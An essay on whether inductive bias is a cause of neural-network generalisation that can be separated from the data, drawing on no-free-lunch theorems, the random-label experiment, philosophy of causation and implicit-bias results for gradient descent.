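# Is Inductive Bias a Separable Cause of Neural Network Generalisation?

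## What inductive bias is and why training data alone cannot fix what a network learns

In machine learning, inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning procedure favour one function over another that fits the data equally well. Researchers use it to explain why neural networks do well on inputs they were not trained on, and some writers on AI safety use it to predict how advanced systems will behave outside their training. Both uses treat inductive bias as a separate cause, one that could in principle vary while the data stayed the same. It is less clear that anyone can separate it from the data in this way.

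A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and returns an output, such as the label "cat". Its architecture consists of the layout of the layers, their connections and the activation functions, which are simple nonlinear functions applied inside the layers. Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes the network's error on a small batch of examples, finds the direction to move each weight to lower that error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats with the next batch.

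Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The standard theory assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, an assumption that *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls crucial to the theory. If the assumption holds, test error estimates the probability that the network will get the next example wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between that probability and the training error.

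### Counting the functions that fit

A yes/no function of seven bits has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so it can be written as a table of 128 rows with a yes or a no in each. If the training data supply the right answer for 64 rows, each of the other 64 can still hold either answer, which leaves 2^64 functions, about 18 billion billion, that agree with every example. On any unseen row, exactly half of these functions have a yes and half a no. Choosing among them uniformly at random would therefore get 32 of the 64 unseen rows right on average, give or take about four. More data would not change the odds on a row that is still unseen. With 100 rows labelled, 2^28 functions remain, and they still split evenly on every unlabelled row.

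A learner that reliably predicts the unseen rows correctly more than half the time must rely on something besides its fit to the examples. This is its inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell gave its usual definition in 1980. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote him in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*: bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training instances. (They widen the term to include consistency, but this section uses the narrower sense.) In their example, a learner must work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit. A learner that favours colour over shape will choose the first and wrongly predict that a blue sphere is stable. The definition is broad enough to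 invite the objection that it doesn't identify a cause, only whatever the data leave unexplained.

A restriction bias removes some functions from consideration. In the seven-bit case, a learner might consider only functions that depend on three bits or fewer. There are at most 35 × 256 = 8,960 of these, and if the true function is among them, 64 randomly chosen labelled rows will nearly always leave just one. A preference bias keeps every function available but ranks them, so that the learner chooses, from the functions that fit the data, the one that depends on the fewest bits. This learner reaches the same function as the restricted one when three bits are enough, and it can still fit the data when more are needed, which the restricted learner cannot.

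In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gives the standard neural example of a restriction, the convolutional network for images. It can be built from a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, by deleting most of the connections and forcing the rest to share weights, so that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in an image. His example of a preference is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of each term. The fitted polynomial is a straight line when the data points lie on one, but uses the higher terms when the points lie on a complicated curve. Wilson thinks restrictions are unnecessary and often harmful. He cites a finding that trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can treat shifted images more uniformly than convolutional networks do, although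 no hard constraint makes them do so.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The even split in the seven-bit table is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an even smaller example. Bowls of oatmeal differ in three yes/no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and the learner knows whether six of them taste good. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one, so every learner has an average error of one half. In general, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when averaged uniformly over all possible labellings.

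Cross-validation means holding back part of the data and choosing the algorithm that does best on it, while anti-cross-validation means choosing the one that does worst. Wolpert draws the corollary that, over all possible targets, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether some algorithms are better than others. They weight all labellings equally, which assumes that the rows one has seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this assumption, and that it amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he uses the uniform distribution to prove things about other distributions, and never proposed it as a description of the world. He adds, rightly, that knowing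 the world is not uniform is no reason to choose one algorithm over another. To justify that choice, one would have to show that the world departs from uniformity in the direction that the algorithm favours.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald spell out a weaker claim that holds on either reading: for every algorithm that maps data alone to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Some bias is therefore unavoidable. Wolpert also expresses the relation between bias and the world mathematically. With a symmetric measure of error, expected performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one for the learner and one for the distribution of problems it faces. Each list can be written down without the other, but neither determines performance by itself.

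The theorems do not imply that each task needs its own bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of a table by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Almost all tables are nearly incompressible: at most one in 524,288 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the table itself. A uniform average over tables is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless data, whereas the labels of the real datasets they examined compress well. If real problems share that much structure, one bias could work for many of them. Whether a preference for simple functions provably does so is a separate mathematical question.

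### Where a bias can come from

Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias, and even a minor part of it can matter. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied little except the activation functions. Of two standard choices, GeLU did better on prose and code, and ReLU did better on mathematics. They then tuned the shapes of the functions on one dataset, froze them, and trained new models with them on other datasets. Shapes tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on prose. Shapes tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the gains from tuning did not come from surface facts such as word frequencies. The models had at most 120 million weights, and the effect may shrink in larger ones. The tuned shapes also make it harder to separate bias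 from data, because the 128 numbers that define them were learned from a dataset in the first round of training and became part of the architecture in the second.

Parametrisation, the way weights represent functions, is easy to overlook because changing it need not change which functions are available. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a positive slope w. If we write w as u² and train u instead, the same slopes are available, but a small step of gradient descent on u changes the slope by an amount proportional to its current size, so training takes a different path through the possible slopes. Parametrisation also affects which functions count as simple. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, a preference for small weights is a preference for small weights *in a particular parametrisation*, and the choice of parametrisation is part of the bias.

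The initialisation is the set of weights a network has at the start of a round of training. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) draws on work in meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to find starting weights that let a network learn a new task quickly. The same architecture can show very different biases depending on its starting weights. The optimiser, such as SGD, is the rule that changes the weights in response to errors. Martens (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argues that people have judged optimisers too much by their speed. A network's error surface has many low points, and different optimisers can reach different ones.

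Another source of inductive bias is the loss, the measure of error that training lowers, together with any regulariser, a term or technique that someone adds to discourage certain solutions. The most common regulariser is weight decay, which penalises large weights. The last source is earlier training, which fits the definition least well. When a developer fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand examples, the starting weights already reflect training on a very large body of text. The effects of that earlier training count as bias relative to the fine-tuning data, but as data relative to the model's whole history. Anyone making a claim about such a model's inductive bias therefore has to specify which round of training they mean.

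Gordon and desJardins observed in 1995 that biases of different kinds may reinforce each other or conflict, and that few people had studied how.

### The random-label experiment

For a long time the standard account of why learners generalise leaned on restriction. A learner that can produce only a limited range of functions cannot fit just anything, so if it does fit the data, the fit means something. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this account under severe strain with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary image networks on the result without retuning anything. These are their accuracies with all the regularisers they tested switched off:

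| Network | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing yields 10 per cent accuracy. The networks learned the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

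Capacity measures how flexibly a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. By a central theorem of the classical theory, if capacity is small relative to the number of examples, training error and true error are probably close for every function in the set, whatever the data. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the true error is 90 per cent, and a learner of small capacity would have a training error near 90 per cent too. The networks' training error was about zero. SGD found these perfect fits, so the range of functions it can reach is large, as is the range the architecture can express. Small capacity therefore cannot explain why the gap between training and true error is only about 14 points when the same Inception network trains on real labels.

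Adding regularisers to the training data still does not determine what a network learns. Weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain, but accuracy was already good without them. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting the random labels, but it did not stop the other networks.

Wilson denies that any of this called for a new theory. Gaussian processes, which put probabilities on functions directly and involve no network, also fit noisy labels and still generalise reasonably well. Older bounds that weight each function by a prior, instead of measuring the size of the whole set of functions, allow for such behaviour. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are informative only when the prior favours functions that fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem. The two sides disagree about what explains the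 good results, but neither defends small capacity as the explanation.

Each row of the table shows one learner trained with two sets of labels, and its test accuracy falls from far above chance with the real labels to chance with the others. The column for real labels shows different networks that all fit the same photographs perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from 52 to 86 per cent. The fully connected network even has slightly more weights than Inception. As in the seven-bit table, more than one function fits the training examples, so something other than those examples determined which one each network learned.

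### Two meanings of generalisation

Those test accuracies were all measured on new photographs of the same kind as the training photographs. People also use "generalisation" for how a system behaves in kinds of situation that were not in its training. Goldblum and colleagues briefly make this distinction, treating test samples from outside the training distribution as a separate matter from problems on which a learner generalises poorly.

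The seven-bit table shows how far apart the two can be. If the 64 labelled rows are a random half of the 128, the unseen rows are of the same kind as the seen ones, and we can estimate how well a learner has done by looking up the correct labels for a few dozen unseen rows and counting its errors. Suppose instead that the seventh bit happened to be 0 in every example collected, and that all 64 such rows are labelled. A learner that fits them makes no errors in training, and none in testing as long as the test examples come from the same source. Yet 2^64 functions still fit the labels, as many as before, and they differ only on rows where the seventh bit is 1, which the test cannot contain.

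No test of the first kind can distinguish among those functions, so learners with equal test scores may well have arrived at different ones. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, reports that when the data are mostly noise, the choice of optimiser can matter even though test losses are statistically indistinguishable, because it determines which of many nearly optimal functions training produces. A bias that explains high test accuracy may therefore not explain how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, which are the main worry for people who study AI safety.

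## What it takes for one cause of learned behaviour to be separable from the others

If inductive bias is everything, other than the data, that makes a learner favour one function over another, then it is a cause of every prediction on a new input. Suppose a network learns 64 rows of the seven-bit table and then answers yes on a row it has not seen. The labelled rows allow either answer, so something other than the data produced the yes, and by definition that is the network's inductive bias. The same explanation would also hold if the network had answered no, so nobody could have used it to predict the answer.

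Writers on AI safety use much the same definition. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith writes that if two models do equally well on the training data but would behave differently on new inputs, the inductive biases determine which one training selects. This is true by definition. To get a prediction, we have to name a particular bias and make a falsifiable claim about it.

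### Four tests for a named bias

If we claim that a network learned function f rather than function g because training favours simple functions, we should be able to define "simple" without looking at what the network learned. For example, we could measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function in a fixed language. The claim would then be false if f's shortest program were no shorter than g's. If our only evidence that f is simple is that the network learned it, no result could count against the claim. Researchers also have many measures of simplicity to choose from, and at least one will often rank f as simpler than g, so they have to choose the measure before they see the result.

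It must also be possible to change the bias while holding the rest fixed. Philosophers call such a change an intervention, and on the interventionist view of causation, X causes Y if, under at least some conditions, changing X alone would change Y. Changing X alone can be difficult. In an example that goes back to John Locke, pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but we can't learn what the colour does this way because pounding changes much else about the almond. Replacing a convolutional network with a fully connected one raises a similar problem. It usually also changes the number of weights, and often the step size at which training works best. An experimenter can match some of these properties between the two networks, but rarely all of them.

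Even a clean intervention can mislead if its effect depends on unusual circumstances. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* discusses Samantha, who lives in a society that denies education to people with dark skin. Different genes for skin colour would have let her learn to read, so her genes meet a minimal condition for causing her illiteracy. Most people would still hesitate to say they caused it, because the connection disappears in a society without the prejudice. There is similar reason to hesitate before calling a bias a cause if it makes a difference only with one dataset, step size and network size. The effect of a named bias should therefore be stable when the other causes vary. No effect is stable under every change, so a claim about a bias should specify the range over which it holds.

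A bias that is well defined, manipulable and stable may still have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Suppose that a model trained to answer questions could have learned to answer truthfully, to answer as a typical person would, or to answer as the questioner hopes, and that all three would give the same answer to every training question. An explanation has to pick out some members of this candidate set and exclude others. "Training favours simple functions" cannot do this until someone shows that one of the three is simpler by the stated measure. If they are about equally simple, training may favour simplicity without this explaining which one the model learned.

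A general learning effect, by contrast, is one that any learner able to fit the data would show. A learner that fits all 128 rows of the seven-bit table gets all 128 right whatever its architecture, so no bias is needed to explain the result. Read strictly, the definition covers little beyond such cases, because for any row outside the data we can build one learner that fits every example and answers yes there, and another that fits every example and answers no. Researchers who attribute a result on new inputs to learning in general must therefore have a narrower class of learners in mind, such as the methods that people actually use. If decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and several kinds of network all show the result, the peculiarities of any one of them are a poor explanation. The result could still come from a bias that they all share, and comparing them with one another cannot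 rule that out.

### Causal specificity

The requirement that a bias choose between candidates is close to causal specificity, an idea the philosopher James Woodward developed in 2010 for causes in biology. His example is a radio. The on/off switch and the tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch determines only whether we hear anything, while the dial determines which station we hear. As Weber (2017) explains in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, Woodward counts a cause as specific to the extent that each of its states leads to only one state of the effect, few of its states lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect can be reached in this way. Weber points out that the relation is more specific the more states it connects and the closer it comes to pairing them one to one.

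Applying Woodward's idea to neural networks is an extrapolation. On the seven-bit table, there are 2^64 ways to label 64 chosen rows, and a learner that fits all 64 labels ends with a different function for each labelling. With everything else fixed, a choice among five architectures can lead to at most five functions. By this count, the training data are a far more specific cause than the architecture. But if the data are already fixed and we want to know which of the functions that fit them the network will learn, the data cannot account for any variation in the learned function, and the choice of architecture may account for all of it.

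Weber also argues that the definition is too broad. Biologists usually say that messenger RNA determines the sequence of a protein, because changing the RNA changes the protein in a highly specific way. But transfer RNA, the molecules that bring amino acids into place, would also meet the definition, because altering which amino acid each molecule carries could make the same messenger RNA yield a vast range of other proteins. Weber proposes counting only interventions that natural processes such as mutation could also bring about and that the organism would survive.

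A similar problem arises with initial weights. In principle, someone could choose starting weights that already compute any function the network can express, which would make initialisation about as specific a cause as the data. Nobody does this for a network that starts from small random weights, so the possibility matters mainly in cases like fine-tuning a language model, where earlier training has already set the weights to compute something very particular. Whether initialisation is a specific cause therefore depends on which changes to it we treat as realistic.

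### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Even if architecture and data both matter, there may be no answer to how much each contributed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that this is often true when an outcome has more than one cause. If two men lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to divide a man's height into inches supplied by his genes and inches supplied by his environment.

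He distinguished this from the question of which of two alternative causes was at work. For example, a doctor can sensibly ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many common genes, each with a small effect. A trained network's function always depends on both inductive bias and data, so "Was it the inductive bias or the data?" is not a question of this kind, though it sounds like one.

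Biologists had tried to get round the difficulty by dividing up variation. In an analysis of variance, they split each individual's deviation from the population average into four parts:

deviation = effect of genes + effect of environment + interaction + remainder

In this equation, the effect of genes is the average deviation of everyone with the same genes, and the effect of environment is the average deviation of everyone in the same environment. The interaction is whatever the sum of these two leaves unexplained for a given combination of genes and environment, and the remainder covers everything else. Lewontin objects that the equation is a tautology, because it measures every cause in units of the trait and defines the last two terms so that the two sides must balance. A small effect of environment could mean that the environment hardly varied, or that it varied a lot but the organisms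 were insensitive to it. To make a claim that could be false, one would have to measure the environment on its own scale, such as temperature in degrees. Inductive bias defined by exclusion has the same fault, because we infer it entirely from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

He also objects that the averages depend on which genes and environments are common in the population. Even when a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes account for all of its variation in a population, a simple change in the environment can alter it completely. Otherwise, he notes, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

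Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, which is a table of the trait for each combination of genes and environment. His example is the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few types did badly at every temperature, but most did better at some temperatures than at others, and many of their curves crossed, so no single ranking of the types held at every temperature. It makes sense to assign each cause a fixed contribution only when the causes are additive, meaning that the difference between two types is the same in every environment. Lewontin saw no reason to assume this in advance. He also warned that a study covering a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction between genes and environment.

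### An example with two networks

His argument concerns genes, and treating an architecture like a genotype and a dataset like an environment is again an extrapolation. Invented numbers can illustrate how the argument would apply to networks. Suppose we train and test a convolutional network and a fully connected one on ordinary photographs, and then do so again after shuffling the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every photograph.

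| Test accuracy (invented) | Intact images | Shuffled images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 90% | 55% |
| Fully connected network | 60% | 60% |

Shuffling an image's pixels by a fixed rule destroys no information, since anyone who knew the rule could reverse it. A fully connected network starts out treating neighbouring and distant pixels alike, so the shuffling makes no difference to it. A convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the shuffling scatters those pixels across the image.

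Using the convolutional network instead of the fully connected one adds 30 points on intact images and subtracts 5 on shuffled ones. If both kinds of image count equally, the average effect of the architecture is 12.5 points. If nine tenths of the tasks involve intact images, the average effect of the same change is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 5 = 26.5 points, more than twice as large, even though both networks are the same as before.

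The share of variance attributed to each cause also depends on how common each kind of image is. With all four cells weighted equally, architecture accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance in accuracy, and the kind of image and the interaction account for about 40 per cent each. When nine tenths of the images are intact, architecture accounts for about 76 per cent and the other two for about 12 per cent each. Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variance. If everyone used convolutional networks, and the two kinds of image were equally common, the variance would rise from about 192 to about 306 squared percentage points, because only the convolutional network is sensitive to the shuffling. Lewontin described the same effect in a population that kept only its more sensitive genotype.

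"Convolution raises accuracy" is thus an unstable claim, true in one column of the table and false in the other. "Convolution raises accuracy when neighbouring pixels are related" is more likely to be stable because it specifies a property of the data. Even then, we don't know which feature of the architecture is responsible, because the table does not separate the effect of local connections from that of shared weights. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, similarly argues that Lewontin's own examples blur the line between effects and measurable factors, and so hide how hard it is to identify the factors behind observed differences between varieties and locations.

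### Where the separation is exact

In Bayesian inference, the contributions of bias and data do come apart exactly. Suppose a learner starts with a probability for each function, called its prior, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees the training data D. For any two functions f and g,

log [P(f | D) / P(g | D)] = log [P(f) / P(g)] + log [P(D | f) / P(D | g)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which express how strongly the learner favours f over g after seeing the data. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which don't depend on the data. The last term is the log likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data would be under f and under g. When f and g fit the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

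Suppose the prior favours f by 8 to 1, and each training label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Each label that g gets right and f gets wrong then divides the odds on f by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After one such label they are 8 to 9, and g is slightly ahead. If the prior had favoured f by 100 to 1, f would still be ahead after two such labels, at 100 to 81, but not after three. Carlsmith says something similar about training in general, where a strong enough bias may lead to a model that fits the data somewhat worse. (He also distinguishes a simplicity that helps a model score well in training from a simplicity that training favours for its own sake. Roughly, the one would enter through the likelihood and the other through the prior.)

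A prior of this kind can pass all four tests. We can write it down before seeing the data and change it while the data stay the same. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 multiplies the posterior odds by 8 whatever the data are, so the prior's effect on the log odds is stable. The prior also distinguishes between candidates whenever it gives them different probabilities. A prior that gives every function the same probability can't do this, which was the difficulty with the seven-bit table.

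The separation is exact only for log odds. If f and g are the only candidates, making the prior eight times more favourable to f raises its probability from 50 to 89 per cent when the odds were otherwise even, but only from 99.90 to 99.99 per cent when they were already 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Test accuracy is further removed from log odds because it depends on many functions at once and on which of them is true. Two learners that follow Bayes' rule perfectly but start from different priors could therefore produce the invented accuracies in the table, including the interaction. This fits Wolpert's result that performance depends on how well the learner matches the problems it is given.

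SGD does not calculate posterior probabilities, so whether its results follow the same equation is an empirical question. One could train one architecture many times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and record how often each function results. The Bayesian description holds only if the odds of ending with f rather than g equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by prior odds that stay the same when the data change. The obvious prior is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute each function, and researchers have tried to measure it.

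An experimenter could observe this condition failing. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs end with f, 50 with g, and the rest with other functions. We then add 20 training examples that f and g both fit. Some of the other functions no longer fit, so f and g should both turn up more often, but the odds between them should still be about 8 to 1. If the odds fell to 2 to 1, the extra examples would have changed the preference between two functions that fit them equally well. SGD could easily behave like this because it computes every step from the data, so an example can affect the path of training as well as which functions fit at the end. Batch size, step size and stopping time can also affect the outcome. We could count them as part of the prior, but only if they shift the odds between f and g by the same factor for every dataset.

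Whether two networks fit the data equally well also depends on how we measure fit. Suppose both classify 1,000 training examples correctly, but one gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other a probability of 0.99. They tie if we count only errors, but if we use the probabilities, as the usual classification loss does, the likelihood ratio is 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, in favour of the more confident network. If we count only errors, we might therefore attribute an effect of the likelihood to the prior.

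The equation would always hold if the prior were chosen separately for each dataset to give the observed results, but such a prior would again be inductive bias by exclusion, expressed mathematically.

### Whether a cause needs a fixed share

Inductive bias could still be a separate cause even if SGD fails to follow the equation. Mortar is a cause of the wall, even though no particular fraction of the wall is due to it. In the invented table, changing the architecture changes accuracy by a definite amount in each column, and an engineer who knows which kind of image she has can rely on that amount. Lewontin insisted that genes and environment are both causes in all his hypothetical cases, even those where one has no average effect.

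In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) notes wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a trait in a single case. He allows that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Like Lewontin, he considers analysis of variance a poor way to measure this, and he proposes a different measure in another article.

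A cause can also matter a great deal without explaining any variation. Weber describes the philosopher Ken Waters's proposal to single out the causes that actually vary in a population and explain its actual differences. If every laboratory used the same architecture, the architecture would explain none of the differences between their models, although changing it might change every model. Weber objects that some cells make only one protein, as the precursors of red blood cells do with haemoglobin. The genes in those cells have no variation in the protein to explain, yet biologists describe their role exactly as they do in other cells. By the same reasoning, the fact that current models share an architecture is no evidence that it has little influence on them.

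So inductive bias can be a real and manipulable cause without having a fixed share. But an effect that varies with the data is harder to use for prediction. Someone who knew only that convolution added 26.5 points on average would expect it to help on shuffled images, where it does harm. Someone with the whole table would avoid that mistake, but to predict the effect on a third kind of image, they would still need a reason to think it is stable beyond the cases measured. Arguments that predict the behaviour of future AI systems from a general preference for simplicity need such a reason too, because those systems will differ from today's in data and training as well as size.

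## What mathematical results attribute to the optimiser, the architecture and simplicity

In a few simplified settings, mathematicians can prove which function a learner will learn, or at least that it will probably learn a good one. Such proofs exist for gradient descent on linear models and for large networks with randomly drawn weights. A related theorem limits the error of any function with a short description. People cite these results as evidence for a bias of the optimiser, the architecture or simplicity. The conditions of each theorem matter because they often include causes other than the one in its title.

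### Gradient descent and the smallest-norm solution

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, w1 and w2, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. The model fits the example when w1 + 2·w2 = 5. These solutions form a straight line in the plane of possible weights.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient equals the prediction minus the label, multiplied by the input. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights by a multiple of the input, (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first prediction is 0, which is 5 too low, so the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). Each later step is half as large as the one before, and the weights approach (1, 2). The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so this is the solution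 nearest to the origin, which means it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Any step size below 0.4 gives the same result, but at 0.4 and above the steps keep overshooting without settling.

The same reasoning works for any linear model with more weights than examples. Each gradient descent step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the total change from the starting weights is also such a combination. Any two solutions make the same predictions on the training inputs, so the difference between them is perpendicular to all of those inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, gradient descent therefore reaches the solution nearest to the starting point, which is the smallest-norm solution if the weights start at zero. The result also holds for small batches, because each batch adds only a combination of its own inputs.

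If we start from (3, 0) instead, the first prediction is 3, which is 2 too low, and gradient descent adds 0.4 × (1, 2) to reach (3.4, 0.8). We can also start at zero but write w2 as 3·v and train v. The model can still express the same functions, but the prediction is now w1 + 6·v, so each step moves (w1, v) by a multiple of (1, 6). Training ends at w1 = 5/37 ≈ 0.14 and v ≈ 0.81, which makes w2 about 2.43.

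The table adds two other update rules. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, which here is always w2. The equal-step rule moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the error, and the steps shrink towards the end. It is a crude stand-in for Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

| Update rule | Start | Form of w2 | Solution (w1, w2) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
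|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | w2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | w2 | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | 3·v | (0.14, 2.43) | 0.14 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 0) | w2 | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Equal steps | (0, 0) | w2 | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

All five models fit the training example perfectly. The optimiser clearly matters, but the first three rows use the same optimiser and differ by more than the last two do. Zhang and colleagues, in a passage that Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, write that SGD on linear models always converges to a solution with small norm. This is true only if SGD starts near zero. From (3000, 0), it would end at (2401, −1198).

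We can still describe the preference of gradient descent exactly. If it starts at (a, b) and we write w2 as c·v, it finds the solution that minimises

(w1 − a)² + (w2 − b)²/c²

The formula doesn't include the training data, so we could write it down in advance, change a, b or c while keeping the data fixed, and predict the resulting solution. Using it amounts to choosing the most probable solution under a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting point. In linear regression, then, inductive bias separates from the data about as cleanly as a Bayesian prior does, though it comes from the optimiser, the initialisation and the parametrisation together. Its effect on a given prediction still depends on the data. For example, all five models predict 10 for the input (2, 4) because it is twice the training input.

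This argument applies only to models that are linear in their weights. In a network with several layers, the gradient's direction depends on the current weights as well as the inputs, so the steps no longer stay within linear combinations of the training inputs.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Classification is different because the usual loss never reaches zero. A linear classifier computes a score by weighting and adding its inputs, and answers yes if the score is positive. The training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights leaves every answer the same but makes the classifier more confident, which lowers the loss. Training can therefore enlarge the weights forever, though only their direction affects the answers.

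Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. They assume that the data are linearly separable, that the loss is smooth and decreases towards zero with an exponential tail, and that the step size is below a limit set by the loss and the data. Then, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

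w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows no faster than log log t. The direction of ŵ defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Because the loss has an exponential tail, an example with a score of s on the correct side contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−s). If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the one with the lower score has e² ≈ 7.4 times as much influence. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights, and their contributions far exceed the initial weights.

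The theorem removes the dependence on initialisation only in the limit. For almost all datasets, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps falls in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, say from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to continue training long after the training error has reached zero. Because the direction converges so slowly, the starting point can still matter after a realistic number of steps.

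The dependence on parametrisation remains even in the limit. Suppose a classifier has one input x and the score w·x + b. Its training examples are a "no" at x = −1 and a "yes" at x = 4. The widest margin puts the boundary halfway between them, at 1.5. The usual way to train b is to treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then minimises w² + b² instead of w² alone, and approaches w = 0.5 and b = −0.5 (up to a common scale), which puts the boundary at 1. The two classifiers therefore label an input at 1.2 differently. Soudry and colleagues describe this effect in general terms and note that the result is not the standard maximum-margin solution.

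Whether gradient descent approaches the maximum margin also depends on the loss. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that it does for a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. Their result also covers linear networks (those without activation functions) of any depth. The kind of margin depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent with small enough steps approaches the largest margin as measured by the sum of the absolute weights, and Soudry and colleagues say that Adam also alters the bias.

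Showing that a large margin leads to good predictions requires another theorem. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the result that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction with standard margin bounds, which imply that classifiers with large margins generalise well. This explanation depends on a property of the data, namely that they have a large margin. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that, for networks that interpolate, bounds based on norms and margins are typically vacuous, meaning that the error they allow is too high to rule anything out.

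### Embedding a small network in a large one

Theorists can study what the architecture contributes by itself using a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights of a large network at random and repeats until the network fits every training example. The procedure is far too slow for realistic datasets, but it involves no training, so the optimiser can't be responsible for the result. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting network, called the student, usually generalises well if a much narrower network, called the teacher, could have produced the labels.

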